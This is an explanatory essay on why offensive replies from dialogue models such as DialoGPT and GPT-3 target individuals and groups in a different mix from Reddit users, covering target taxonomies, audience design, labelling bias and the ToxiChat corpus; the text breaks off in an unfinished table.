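# Why generated dialogue can diverge from its training data in who it targets

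## How dialogue models produce replies, and what it means to target someone

A dialogue model is a program that writes the next message in a conversation. It learns to do this from very large collections of messages that people wrote to one another, so one would expect it to pick up their habits, including the bad ones. In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) studied replies to Reddit threads and found that two models, DialoGPT and GPT-3, agreed with offensive comments more readily than with harmless ones, as Reddit users do. But the models' own offensive replies targeted individuals more often, and demographic groups other than women less often, than Reddit users' replies did.

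Explaining that gap takes some knowledge of how a model arrives at a reply, and some care over what counts as going for someone.

### From probabilities to a reply

Both programs are language models. Given a stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for everything that could come next. The units are tokens, which Chang and Bergen (2023), in *Language Model Behavior*, describe as roughly words or pieces of words; a typical vocabulary holds between 30,000 and 250,000 of them. To write a reply, a program picks one token, adds it to the text, runs the model again on the longer text, and carries on until it picks a token that stands for the end of the message. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *DialoGPT*, write it this way, where tokens 1 to *m* are the conversation so far (*S*) and tokens *m*+1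 to *N* are the reply (*T*):

$$p(T \mid S) = \prod_{n=m+1}^{N} p(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1})$$

Nothing in this formula represents a person or a group. A model produces an attack when each word is likely enough given the words before it, and small differences in wording determine the target. In an invented example, a model replying to a complaint about football referees gives "You" a probability of 0.04 as the first word and "They" 0.02. The words "are clueless" follow "You" with probability 0.01 and "They" with probability 0.03. "You are clueless" then has a probability of 0.0004 and "They are clueless" 0.0006. If a change such as a different prompt doubles the probability of an opening "You", the attack on the person who complained becomes more likely than the other, at 0.0008, even though the probabilities of the words that follow "You" and "They" stay the same.

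Training sets these probabilities by running the model over existing text and adjusting its internal numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. DialoGPT was trained on text from Reddit, where people reply to posts and to one another's comments in branching threads. Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft treated each path from the first post to a last reply as one training example, which gave them about 147 million exchanges from 2005 to 2017. OpenAI's GPT-3 is a general-purpose model that becomes a dialogue model only through its prompt, the text that comes before the reply. If training worked perfectly, and a program then drew replies at random from the resulting probabilities, attacks on each kind of target would appear about as often as in comparable conversations in the training data, which is why the 2021 result looks odd.

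Chat assistants go through more training after this. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from curated, human-written examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward is a prediction of which response people would prefer. The 2021 comparison used the original GPT-3 model, davinci, which Chang and Bergen note had no such tuning. DialoGPT had none either. (Zhang and colleagues tried a form of reinforcement learning on it, but the model soon did little more than repeat the message it was answering, and they left the idea for later.) So post-training cannot explain why these two models' targets differed from those of Reddit users, though it may well matter for later assistants.

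The last step is decoding, which turns the probabilities into words. One method always takes the most probable token. Others draw tokens at random, usually after cutting off the unlikely ones, as nucleus sampling does. Beam search builds several candidate replies in parallel and ranks them by overall probability. Random drawing will occasionally produce an insult that has a probability of one in a thousand, but a method that takes only the top candidate will probably never produce it.

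### Addressee, third party, group

Suppose Sam writes, in an online forum, that the city should close Mill Road to cars. Three people answer:

- "You have obviously never read a map in your life."
- "The mayor who dreamed this up is a crook."
- "Cyclists are selfish, every last one."

All three messages have the same addressee, Sam, but they differ in their target, the person or group that the negative remark is about. Only the first targets Sam, so it is an addressee-directed attack. The second targets a third party, someone the writer talks about but not to. The third is group-directed, meaning it attacks people as members of a group.

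Some insults fit more than one heading. "You people never pay for anything" is addressed to Sam but also condemns a group to which the writer assigns him, so it belongs under both the first heading and the third. A slur directed at one person similarly attacks both that person and a group. Many attacks don't name their target. A reader may have to look two comments back to learn who "they" are in "They should all go home". *Introducing CAD* (Vidgen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) presents a set of annotated Reddit conversations. Its annotators recorded when they needed earlier messages to make a judgement, which happened for roughly 25 to 32% of the abusive content.

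Most research uses a coarser division. *Understanding Abuse* (Waseem, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) proposed sorting abusive language by whether it targets a particular individual or a group in general, and by whether it is explicit or implicit. *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019) turned the first distinction into labels that many later datasets borrowed. "Individual" covers a famous person, a named individual or an unnamed participant in the conversation. "Group" covers people whom the post treats as a unit because of a shared characteristic, such as ethnicity, gender, sexual orientation, political affiliation or religion. "Other" covers remaining targets, such as organisations, events and issues.

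The first label, "individual", doesn't distinguish between attacks on Sam and attacks on the mayor. Vidgen and colleagues separated the two, for the first time as far as they knew, and found them almost equally common on Reddit, with 560 cases of abuse directed to a person in the thread and 552 of abuse about a person outside it. Reading "individual" as "the person being answered" would be wrong about half the time on those data. A finding that models attack "individuals" more than humans do therefore doesn't show whether they attack the person they are answering or someone outside the conversation.

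### How often people attack each kind of target

The available counts are not enough to establish a normal human mix of targets to compare a model with. The percentages below are shares of targeted offence only.

| Source | Material | Individual | Group | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zampieri and colleagues | 14,100 English tweets, found by keyword | 2,507 (61%) | 1,152 (28%) | 430 (11%) |
| Sigurbergsson and Derczynski | 3,600 Danish Reddit and Facebook comments, mostly a random selection | 95 (38%) | 121 (48%) | 36 (14%) |
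| Vidgen and colleagues | 26,550 English Reddit entries from 16 communities | 1,112 (21%) | 4,078 (79%) | no such label |

The Danish figures come from *Offensive Language and Hate Speech Detection for Danish* (Sigurbergsson and Derczynski, 2019), which adopts the three labels but defines "individual" slightly more narrowly, as someone who is part of the conversation. In the last row, the group figure is the sum of abuse of identities (2,712) and abuse of affiliations such as parties or professions (1,366). An entry can have more than one label.

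The share of individuals falls from three fifths of the total to one fifth. Platform, language, definitions and sampling all change between the rows, so the table cannot show how much each contributes, but sampling alone could have a large effect. Zampieri and colleagues searched Twitter for phrases likely to bring up offensive posts. They kept "you are", "he is" and "she is", but dropped "they are" because only 5.9% of the tweets it found in a trial were offensive. This search favours remarks about individuals. However, half of their tweets came from political keywords, including "liberals" and "conservatives", which favour remarks about groups. The mix also varies within the dataset, with individuals making up 47% of the targets in the 860 tweets set aside for testing.

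*Hate Lingo* (ElSherief, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) is an extreme case of a selection effect, a difference that comes from how someone chose the examples rather than from how their writers behave. The researchers wanted clear examples of hate speech against particular people, so from their main Twitter collection they kept only tweets that mentioned another account and contained a word such as "you" or "your". Their final dataset has 29,086 tweets of directed hate and 2,543 of generalised hate. This proportion reflects the collection rule and is little evidence of how common each kind is on Twitter. That did not matter for their study, which compared the language of the two kinds, but it would invalidate a comparison of whom people and a model target.

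A fair comparison therefore requires human and generated replies to the same posts, or at least to posts chosen in the same way.

### Rates and shares

"More attacks on the addressee" can mean two things. The invented counts below cover 1,000 human replies and 1,000 model replies, and omit third parties for simplicity.

| | Human replies | Model replies |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive replies | 300 | 100 |
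| of these, group-directed | 200 | 40 |
| of these, addressee-directed | 100 | 60 |
| Addressee-directed, as a rate (of all replies) | 10% | 6% |
| Addressee-directed, as a share (of offensive replies) | 33% | 60% |

Someone who talks to this model is less likely to be insulted than someone who posts on the forum, but when the model is offensive, it targets the addressee nearly twice as often as forum users do. This share is the rate of addressee-directed attacks divided by the rate of all offence. It is higher for the model because total offence fell proportionally more than addressee-directed attacks, which fell to three fifths of the human level while group-directed attacks fell to one fifth.

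A company that wants to know how often its users will meet abuse needs the rate, while the share is more informative about what kind of offence a model has retained from its training data. The 2021 finding concerns the makeup of the offence. Both models gave offence less often than the Reddit users did, so the finding does not by itself imply that anyone faced more personal attacks.

In real data, the percentage of attacks aimed at individuals also depends on the denominator. The Twitter data of Zampieri and colleagues contain 2,507 attacks on individuals, which are 61% of targeted offensive tweets, 54% of all offensive tweets (some are just swearing, with no target) and 18% of all tweets. Comparing the first percentage from one study with the third from another would show a large difference even if the two datasets were alike.

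### Where a gap can arise

A difference in who is targeted can arise at any of the several stages between people's conversations and the finished table of a model's targets.

1. The comparison data. Researchers often set generated text beside human text from which the model never learned. DialoGPT's training data end in 2017, while the Reddit threads that Baheti and colleagues used date from May to October 2019. If Reddit users changed whom they insulted in the meantime, the change would look like something the model did.

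2. Filtering of the training data. Zhang and colleagues removed exchanges whose reply matched a large list of offensive phrases, left out many communities that were likely to be offensive, and threw away very bland replies. What remained was milder than Reddit and probably different in kind. Contempt for a group often comes with a slur, which a phrase list catches, whereas "I feel sorry for your kids" has no bad word in it. A filter of this sort might thus thin out group-directed attacks more than personal ones. That is a conjecture, which one could test by counting targets before and after the filter.

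3. Learning errors. Chang and Bergen describe many faults of language models as patterns that the model stretches too far or not far enough. "You have no idea what you're talking about" fits under almost any comment, while a jibe at a particular community's favourite enemy fits under few, so a model could overuse the first and miss the second. Zhang and colleagues suspect something related: that a well-trained model's reply tends to lie near the middle of all the replies people might give, "averaging out" the individual ones.

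4. What the prompt says about the audience. Baheti and colleagues opened GPT-3's prompt by announcing a "conversation thread between multiple people on Reddit". DialoGPT received the comments without any such announcement. Words about who is present are part of the text from which the model computes its probabilities, and a prompt that announced a private chat between two people might well make "you" more likely.

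5. Post-training. Blender, a chatbot from Facebook, learned first from 1.5 billion Reddit threads and then from about 5,000 polite conversations between paid crowd workers. Training of that kind can lower the rate of every sort of attack, and it can also change the shares if some sorts fall further than others.

6. Decoding. The DialoGPT and GPT-3 replies of 2021 came from nucleus sampling and Blender's from beam search, so any contrast between Blender and the other two mixes a difference of model with a difference of rule.

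7. Labelling. A person or a program has to decide which replies are offensive and whom they target. Errors that fall equally on human and generated text mostly blur a difference. Errors that follow some feature more common in one of the two can produce a difference from nothing.

The word "you" is such a feature, at least when language models do the labelling. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) compared labels from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 with those of human raters on 1.25 million news comments. Among comments that most raters considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those without a second-person word as toxic and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater, judged against the other raters, flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku labelled a friendly recommendation of an "awesome article" toxic when it began "I recommend you" but not when it began "I recommend they".

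To check whether comments that say "you" are simply ruder in ways the raters missed, Yue and Vance changed only the pronouns. On clearly harmless replies from further down in a thread, putting "you" into the third person cut the share Haiku flagged from 28.4% to 19.5%, so the word itself causes some of the flags. All seven language models they tried shared this bias. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic enlarged the false trend the researchers were tracking, an apparent rise in toxicity deeper in a thread.

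If a dialogue model says "you" more often than people do, a labeller like this will report extra attacks on the addressee even when there are none. The size of this error is hard to estimate because it varies with the material. In conversations between people and chatbots, where most harmless turns address the other party, a second-person word did not raise Haiku's false alarms, although Haiku still flagged turns with three or more such words more often than turns with none. The 2021 labels came from five crowd workers per thread. If those workers resembled the news-comment raters, whose false alarms rose only from 6% to 10%, the word "you" can account for little of the shift towards individuals that Baheti and colleagues saw.

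## How people adapt what they say to who is listening

Whoever types "Cyclists are selfish, every last one" under Sam's post about Mill Road knows that other people will read it, and probably has some idea of what they think about cyclists. A dialogue model has only the conversation and the rest of its prompt, which may contain no information about readers. If people choose whom to attack partly to please an audience, a model without that information could attack a different mix of targets.

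Speakers adapt what they say to their listeners, which linguists call audience design. Most of the evidence concerns pronunciation and descriptions of objects, so it supports an explanation of insults only indirectly.

### Newsreaders on two stations

In the 1970s New Zealand's public broadcaster ran two Auckland radio stations, YA and ZB, from the same studios. The stations shared newsreaders, who might switch between them during the day. YA's listeners had higher social status than ZB's. *Language style as audience design* (Bell, 1984) compared how four of these newsreaders pronounced the "t" between vowels on each station. New Zealanders sometimes soften this sound, so that "writer" sounds close to "rider".

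The soft "t" is informal, and its frequency varies with social class. Silby's *t-flapping in New Zealand English* (2008) used recordings made between 1994 and 2007 and found it in 14 to 56% of possible places, depending on the speakers' age, sex and occupation. In the pooled counts, non-professional speakers used it in 48% of possible places and professionals in 34%. All four of Bell's newsreaders softened more of their "t"s on ZB than on YA.

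The same four newsreaders spoke on both stations, so their age, class and upbringing cannot explain the shift. Neither can topic or setting, because they read the same news in the same rooms. Bell, in *Audience Referee design*, calls this a "natural matched guise", after experiments in which listeners hear one person speak in two different styles. Four people are a small sample, but a larger count supports the finding. Bell also measured how often newsreaders dropped consonants from the end of a word, as when "west side" becomes "wes' side". Across 3,317 cases on seven stations, the higher the status of a station's audience, the fewer consonants its newsreaders dropped.

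At the time, most researchers followed William Labov, who held that people speak more formally the more attention they give to their own speech. But a newsreader has no obvious reason to regularly give more attention to a bulletin on one station than to the same bulletin on another. Bell also went back to an experiment Labov had cited, in which one person spoke with and without noise in the earphones, both facing the interviewer and facing away. For the "th" in words like "think", turning away made the speech less standard with or without noise, by 24 percentage points in one case and 9 in the other. Noise shifted it by 10 points in one seating position and by 5 points in the opposite direction in the other. But for the "th" in "them", noise had the larger effect.

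It is less clear what the newsreaders were adapting to, since they could not hear their listeners. On YA they moved towards the BBC accent, which was not how most of the audience spoke, although Bell argues that the audience regarded it as the right way to read the news. Bell's *Leaving Home* describes the same gradient across the Auckland stations, with the BBC at the prestigious end. The newsreaders may have learned each station's house style from colleagues and managers. The comparison rules out speaker and topic as explanations, but it can't distinguish a response to listeners from a response to an employer's idea of them.

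Bell reanalyzed data that Nikolas Coupland had collected on the face-to-face conversations of an assistant in a travel agency. Her clients' use of the soft "t" ranged from 0% among professionals to 80% among unskilled workers. Hers was 26% with professionals and 67% with unskilled workers. On the four features Coupland measured, she moved on average 55% of the way from her usual level to that of clients from lower classes than her own, but she adapted little to clients from higher ones. Her use of the soft "t" also changed with the topic. When she talked with colleagues, it differed by 31 percentage points between work and other subjects, compared with 55 points between the two most different groups of clients.

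A weaker example comes from Meyerhoff (2006), *Introducing Sociolinguistics*, which describes a man in Vanuatu who told the same story to his family and to a foreign researcher. He left out the subject pronoun in 71% of clauses with his family and 62% with her. He may have kept more pronouns for her to make the story easier for a non-native speaker to follow, but the two versions had only about 70 and 65 clauses, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

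### Listeners who are not addressed

Bell sorted listeners into roles by whether the speaker knows they are there, accepts them as participants and addresses them. The last column of the table applies these roles to Sam's thread.

| Role | Known | Accepted | Addressed | In the Mill Road thread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | yes | yes | yes | Sam |
| Auditor | yes | yes | no | Other people posting in the thread |
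| Overhearer | yes | no | no | Silent visitors whom the writer expects |
| Eavesdropper | no | no | no | Someone who copies the thread into a dataset years later |

According to Bell, the addressee has the most influence on how someone speaks, the auditor has less and the overhearer less again. Eavesdroppers have none, because the speaker doesn't know about them. One speaker of Hawaiian Creole shifted three features of his speech towards standard English by an average of 62 points when he talked to an outside researcher instead of a friend. When the researcher merely joined a group of his friends, the shift was 29 points. In a Swedish study of twelve features, the equivalent averages were 28 and 12. Bell guessed that each step outwards might halve the effect, but he called this "pure supposition" and had no measurements of pronunciation for overhearers.

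The ranking can change in public. Bell notes that in a broadcast interview, the audience at home probably matters more to the speakers than the person they are answering. A public thread is more like that interview than a chat between two friends. Speakers may also misjudge who is listening. During the 1976 US presidential campaign, Jimmy Carter spoke coarsely about lust to a *Playboy* interviewer, which suited the interviewer and the magazine's usual readers. His remarks most offended religious supporters who would not normally have seen the magazine.

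Speakers also respond to people who aren't there, which Bell calls referee design. Welsh people talking to an Englishman who had disparaged their language adopted a broader Welsh accent. A boy in Reading who hated school did not shift towards standard English on one key feature when he spoke to a teacher. Both favoured the speech of their own absent group over the addressee's. Somebody quarrelling with one opponent in private might similarly condemn that opponent's religion or party as if an approving crowd were present. This complicates any explanation that depends on real onlookers.

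### Remarks meant for more than one person

A speaker can intend a remark partly for its auditors. Clark and Carlson (1982), in *Hearers and speech acts*, argue that a speaker performs two acts with every utterance. The first, such as a promise, question or accusation, is directed at the addressee. The second informs all the participants, including the addressee, of the first. The person who writes "You have obviously never read a map in your life" accuses Sam and also lets everyone else in the thread know about the accusation.

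In *Footing* (1979), the sociologist Erving Goffman used the term innuendo for cases in which a speaker talks to one person while giving the words a second, disparaging meaning that the speaker can deny. The target may be the addressee, another participant or a bystander. Suppose that Priya has also posted about Mill Road, but without reading the plan, and someone replies to Sam, "At least you read the plan before posting." The target is Priya, but someone who labels the reply without the rest of the thread will probably see only a compliment to Sam.

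Experiments suggest that people keep track of such roles. In *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) asked speakers to describe odd figures to one partner and then to another. Speakers shortened their descriptions as they worked with the first partner, and they kept using the short ones with a new partner who had been a silent participant in the first conversation. They were less efficient with a new partner who had not taken part, even one who had heard everything and seen the figures.

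People writing online have to guess who is reading. Broadcasters have long had the same problem, and one piece of advice, according to Nieman Lab's *Why do broadcast journalists look and talk the way they do?* (2024), is to imagine talking to a particular listener. In *I Tweet Honestly, I Tweet Passionately* (2011), Alice Marwick and danah boyd asked Twitter users whom they imagined as their readers. Some named friends or fans, while others said they wrote for themselves. Marwick and boyd use the term "context collapse" to describe how a platform merges audiences that a person would normally keep apart, such as relatives, employers and friends. A writer's choice of target should therefore depend on the audience they imagine. If that audience is a circle of like-minded people, contempt for outsiders may seem safe even when many of the actual readers would object.

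### When speakers fail to adapt

In *When do speakers take into account common ground?* (1996), the psychologists William Horton and Boaz Keysar concluded that people first plan what to say from their own point of view, then adjust it for the listener if they have time. They had people describe shapes to a listener. Sometimes both could see a second shape for comparison, and sometimes only the speaker could. A phrase such as "the small circle" is most useful when the listener can also see a larger circle. Speakers with time to think used such comparisons more when the listener could see both shapes, but speakers who had to start quickly did not.

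Defenders of audience design can accept much of this, since the unhurried speakers did adapt. Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, propose that speakers weigh how well the listener will recover the message against the effort of producing it, so one would expect partial adaptation. They cite many cases in which people do make the effort. Speakers describing postcards of New York used bare place names for a fellow New Yorker and fuller descriptions for others. In another study, people reused a computer's words more often when a start-up screen presented the machine as basic rather than advanced.

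Other apparent failures to consider the listener may actually help the listener. For example, people often say "the small blue pin" when "the small pin" would be enough. Degen, Hawkins and colleagues (2019), in *When redundancy is useful*, built a mathematical model in which words fit objects more or less well instead of being either true or false of them. In the model, adding a colour word makes the listener more likely to find the right pin, so a speaker who weighs this gain against the effort of saying the word will often include it.

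This dispute is about adapting to be understood, while the question here is about adapting to win approval. Any reader can understand an insult to cyclists, whether or not the writer thought about who would enjoy it. Forum writers also don't face the deadline that Horton and Keysar's hurried speakers did. But people write angry replies quickly, and if Horton and Keysar's conclusion carries over, replies sent within seconds should depend less on the audience than replies drafted and revised first.

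### Hate aimed at a person and hate about a group

The Twitter study by ElSherief and colleagues also compared the wording of directed and generalised hate, though its collection rule strongly favoured hate directed at individuals. Directed hate was more informal and angrier, with more name-calling, fewer words typical of analytic writing and more words that suggest authority. Generalised hate was more often about religion and had more words for killing, such as "exterminate", and for quantity, such as "million".

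These differences fit the idea that people use the two kinds of tweet for different purposes. Name-calling is a way to hurt or dominate someone who will read it, while a claim about millions of people resembles an argument addressed to the public. But both kinds were public, so the study did not compare messages with and without onlookers. The collection rule probably also produced some of the contrast, because directed tweets had to contain a word such as "you", and the study's word-counting software scores text with many pronouns as less analytic.

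In generated text, wording and target can change together. A model that has begun a reply in a casual, angry tone may be more likely to go on to attack the addressee because that tone and such attacks often occur together in its training data. This can happen even if the model has no representation of an audience.

### The audience hypothesis

The hypothesis is that people attack groups more when they expect sympathetic onlookers. Telling Sam that he can't read a map may hurt him even if nobody else sees it. Telling him that cyclists are selfish does little to him if he doesn't cycle, and much of the appeal may be that other readers will agree.

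This is plausible, but the evidence above doesn't establish it. Bell found that audiences affect how newsreaders pronounce a "t", which is different from affecting whom people condemn. On Clark and Carlson's account, someone who insults a person in a public thread is also informing everyone else present. Humiliating Sam may please a crowd at least as much as abusing cyclists does. The hypothesis holds only if attacks on groups depend on onlookers more than personal attacks do.

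Training then removes most of the information about onlookers. DialoGPT's training data treats each path through a thread as a separate example, so Sam's post and its three answers would become three exchanges, each with one post and one reply. Each exchange keeps the words in order but omits the other answers, the votes, the community's name and any sign of how many people were reading. Some traces of the audience remain in the text itself, such as "everyone here knows" or a community's slang.

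According to the hypothesis, a model asked for one reply to one message produces what people tend to write when nobody else is present, with fewer attacks on groups and relatively more on the addressee.

That last step does not follow from the loss of information alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a forum's offensive replies appear in front of sympathetic onlookers, and 80% of those attack groups. Of the other half, 30% do, so the overall rate is 55%. A well-trained model that can't tell the two situations apart will attack groups in 55% of its offensive replies in both. That rate is too low for threads with sympathetic onlookers and too high for the rest, but it matches the forum's average.

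An overall gap requires another cause. The prompt might lead the model to treat every conversation as private, which would lower the share to 30%. Or the researchers might test the model mainly on threads with sympathetic onlookers, where people reach 80% and the model stays at 55%. In the second case, the loss of information matters only because the test threads differ from the training threads.

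Neither model from the 2021 study fits the private-conversation version well. DialoGPT learned from flattened threads and received its test conversations in a similar form, so the format didn't mark them as private. GPT-3 had learned from many kinds of text, including some in which two people talk alone, but its prompt described a conversation among several people on Reddit. The version based on unusual test threads is more promising for DialoGPT, especially since Zhang and colleagues excluded many offensive communities from its training data.

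There are also simpler explanations than this hypothesis. Baheti and colleagues link the models' agreement with offensive comments to echo chambers, where onlookers are sympathetic. But a model could learn to agree from the words of such threads without learning anything about who was watching. For today's chat assistants, which usually answer one user in private, post-training is an obvious alternative cause of any difference.

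### How to test it

A language model can adapt what it says to its listener, at least when researchers build it to do so. *Speaking the Language of Your Listener* (2023) trained a model to describe one of six pictures to a listener model that knew about only one subject area, such as food or vehicles. These listeners picked the right picture 83% of the time in their own area and 19% outside it, barely better than guessing. The researchers then added a component that predicted whether the listener would understand a planned description and, if not, adjusted the speaker's internal state before it produced another. This raised the listeners' accuracy. For a listener that knew only indoor scenes, the speaker could identify a picture of food by mentioning the bookshelves in it.

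The adaptation came from the added component, which had learned from the behaviour of that kind of listener. The adaptation was to what the listener knew, not to what they would applaud. The result therefore doesn't show whether an ordinary dialogue model changes its targets when its prompt describes a different audience.

No study appears to have tested the audience hypothesis by changing only the described audience. Such an experiment would need few resources. A researcher could give one model the same posts, with the same decoding settings, and vary only the sentence in the prompt that describes the audience. In one condition, only the post's author will see the reply. In another, the reply will appear in a public forum whose members mostly share the replier's views. A third condition could use a public forum whose members mostly disagree, to separate the effect of sympathetic onlookers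 from the effect of any onlookers. The people labelling the replies should not see which sentence the model received, and they should count attacks on the addressee, third parties and groups separately.

If the hypothesis is right, the share of offensive replies that attack a group should be highest in the sympathetic forum and lower in private, where attacks on the addressee should account for most of the difference. The prediction is about shares because a private setting might also make the model more polite overall. If Bell's ranking carries over from pronunciation to insults, changing the onlookers should have a smaller effect than changing the addressee, for example from a cyclist to a driver.

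Finding no difference in targets would count against the hypothesis only if the model had taken the audience description into account. One check is whether it greets "everyone" more often in the public conditions. If it does, but the mix of targets stays the same, the described audience doesn't determine that model's targets. An increase in attacks on absent individuals, without an increase in attacks on the addressee, would also fit the hypothesis poorly.

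Even a positive result would show only that a prompt can change whom the model targets. To test whether flattening causes the gap, someone would have to train two copies of a model on the same threads, one on the usual flattened text and one on text that also includes each community's name and each comment's votes. If the loss of this information is responsible, the second copy should come closer to people's mix of targets in each community, provided it receives the same information when it replies. If both copies differ from people's mix by the same amount, something else causes the gap.

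The claim that people attack groups because of onlookers needs its own test, ideally one that compares the same writers in public threads and in private messages. If they attack groups just as often in private, onlookers are not the reason. The idea could still be partly right if the writers are performing for an imagined group, as referee design suggests they might be. But then removing real onlookers from the training data would not explain why a model attacks groups less.

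## Replies to Reddit threads by DialoGPT and GPT-3

The evidence that models direct more of their offence at individuals comes from ToxiChat, a corpus that Baheti and colleagues built from 2,000 Reddit threads. Each thread ends with two added replies, one from DialoGPT and one from GPT-3. Both models are old, and today's heavily post-trained chat assistants shouldn't be expected to behave like them. But the older models' behaviour came fairly directly from human text, which makes them a good case for studying how a model's targets can differ from people's.

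### Building ToxiChat

A thread in ToxiChat starts with a title and a post, followed by one or more comments. The threads come from all of Reddit and from a separate pool of ten communities with many offensive threads. Four of the ten are largely about women, men and the relations between them (r/Braincels, r/MensRights, r/MGTOW and r/TwoXChromosomes). The rest are r/AskThe_Donald, r/Libertarian, r/atheism, r/islam, r/lgbt and r/unpopularopinion.

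The researchers took 500 threads at random from each pool. Offensive language is rare in a random sample, so they took another 500 from each pool, choosing only threads in which a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, had flagged the last comment as offensive with a probability of at least 0.7. The corpus therefore has 1,000 random threads and 1,000 flagged ones.

Each model then replied to the last comment. The researchers used a medium-sized DialoGPT, with 345 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion. After its opening sentence about people on Reddit, GPT-3's prompt listed the comments in order, each with a label for its writer. Neither model received the title or the post, because DialoGPT had been trained only on comments. Both used nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9, which draws each token at random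 from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. This sampling rule may also affect who gets mentioned.

Five crowd workers labelled each thread. They judged whether each message was toxic, rude or disrespectful towards anyone, and could answer "yes", "maybe", "no" or "not sure". The researchers counted a message as offensive if at least two of the five workers answered "yes" or "maybe". For offensive messages, the workers picked targets from a list of 44. Three are individuals: a celebrity or personality, an individual or Reddit user, and the author of the comment. The other 41 are groups, such as women, Muslims, veterans, liberals and people from a particular region. Workers also recorded whether each message agreed with each earlier one, disagreed with it or was neutral.

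Labelling targets requires a lot of judgement. Ecosyste.ms' *Toxic Classification Model* (2024), which hosts a copy of the corpus's documentation, includes a thread about why libertarians are unpopular on Reddit. DialoGPT's reply calls socialism bad and adds "don't tell me how to vote". Socialists are the only target listed, although the second remark is plainly aimed at another commenter.

Workers often disagreed. Baheti and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.42 for offensiveness and 0.22 for stance. Pairs of workers gave the same answer in 82.8% of cases for offensiveness and 85.1% for stance, but most messages are inoffensive and neutral, so two workers would often match by chance. The workers' combined labels did better, with F1 scores of 0.91 for offensiveness and 0.94 for stance when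 compared with one person's careful labels for 40 threads. (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) The researchers give no such figures for the targets.

The corpus contains 8,623 messages, 4,000 of them from the models, and 12,492 stance labels. A thread with a post and one comment needs five labels: one for the comment and two for each model's reply. A thread with a post and two comments needs nine. These totals fit only if 1,377 threads have one comment and 623 have two, which gives 2,623 human comments to compare with the models' 4,000 replies.

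### Agreement with offensive comments

Reddit users agreed with earlier messages 41.62% of the time when the messages were offensive and 12.89% of the time when they were not. DialoGPT and GPT-3 learned a weaker form of this tendency, and each was almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one.

Baheti and colleagues suggest that people hesitate to engage with an offensive comment unless they agree with it. Suppose 100 people read such a comment, and 20 approve while 80 object. If half of those who approve reply, but only one in twenty of those who object, the comment gets ten approving replies and four hostile ones. The thread looks like an echo chamber because 71% of the replies are approving, although 80% of the readers objected. A model trained on the thread learns only from the replies and gets no information about the readers who didn't reply.

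This explanation is plausible but untested, because testing it would require data on readers who stayed silent. A simpler explanation is that offensive comments mostly appear in communities whose members agree with them.

The figure of 41.62% is probably too high for ordinary Reddit threads. In ToxiChat, 90.7% of the human comments that agreed with an earlier offensive message were themselves labelled offensive. So when the researchers chose threads for an offensive last comment, they also picked up many comments that agreed with an offensive message. However, they also ran their own classifiers over five million threads from the same six months that weren't chosen this way, and again found that users agreed with offensive comments about three times as often as with safe ones. The classifiers were trained on ToxiChat, so this check isn't fully independent, and the stance classifier was not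 very accurate, but it's good evidence that the pattern doesn't come entirely from how they chose the threads. They ran no comparable check on targets.

Agreement and offensiveness can also change separately. After further training on inoffensive replies, DialoGPT was tested on 500 new threads ending in an offensive comment. Its offensive replies fell from 29.6% to 16.0%, but its agreement rose from 13.8% to 18.4%. Human raters who read replies to 250 of these threads found that Facebook's Blender, which was trained on polite conversations, was offensive less often than DialoGPT (13.6% against 26.0%) but agreed more often (26.0% against 21.2%), often beginning its replies with "I know right?"

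Training on replies that were both inoffensive and neutral in stance worked better. According to human raters, it cut DialoGPT's agreement from 21.2% to 17.2% and its offensive replies from 26.0% to 18.4%. These evaluations did not record whom the replies targeted, so they don't show whether milder models also attack a different mix of people.

### More attacks on individuals, and on women

According to the paper, Reddit users directed offensive comments at demographic groups, including women, feminists, religious people and LGBTQ people, and at individuals, such as celebrities and other Reddit users. The models' replies were "more offensive towards individuals and women", and on average made more personal attacks, as opposed to attacks on a demographic group.

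The Next Web's *GPT-3 mimics human love for ‘offensive’ Reddit comments, study finds* (2021) reported this as a contrast between chatbots that attack individuals and Reddit users who attack groups. It left out that the chatbots also attacked women, who are a group, and that Reddit users also attacked individuals. The exception for women is hard to reconcile with any theory that explains the shift by saying models avoid attacking groups in general, including the theory that they do so because they lack an approving audience for such attacks.

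The exception may arise because people insult women in many parts of Reddit and the wider web but attack feminists or religious people in fewer places. A model that reproduces common patterns better than rare ones would keep the insults to women and lose some of the attacks on the other groups. This is a guess that the researchers did not test.

"Individuals" covers all three individual labels, not only the comment's author. The published version of the paper, also by Baheti and colleagues, gives two examples that both count as personal attacks on individuals. In one, a bot replies to a comment about anti-feminism with "The only thing we want to burn is your bullshit," attacking the comment's author, whom it is addressing. In the other, a bot replies to someone who has just criticised both American parties by calling two celebrities, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, "trash", which more or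 less sides with the addressee.

The paper presents the evidence as charts of the ten most frequent targets for Reddit users, DialoGPT and GPT-3, and the accompanying passage gives no percentages or statistical test. A top-ten chart is also a poor way to compare attacks on individuals with attacks on groups, because there are three labels for individuals and 41 for groups, so attacks on groups may be spread over many labels that never reach the top ten. This matters most for DialoGPT, which gave only 179 offensive replies in 2,000, compared with GPT-3's 389. If DialoGPT had attacked 30 different groups twice each, the chart would show few of those 60 attacks. Adding up the counts for all 44 labels would avoid this problem, and the released corpus contains the data needed to do so.

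### Comparing selected comments with unselected replies

Even complete counts would not fix a bigger problem with the comparison. The researchers chose the last comments in the flagged half because a classifier had labelled them offensive, but they did not select the models' replies this way. These flagged comments make up 1,000 (38%) of the 2,623 human comments and probably include most of the offensive ones. If they attack groups more often than other offensive comments do, people will look more hostile to groups than they normally are.

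The invented numbers below show how large the effect could be.

| | Random half | Flagged half | Both halves |
|---|---|---|---|
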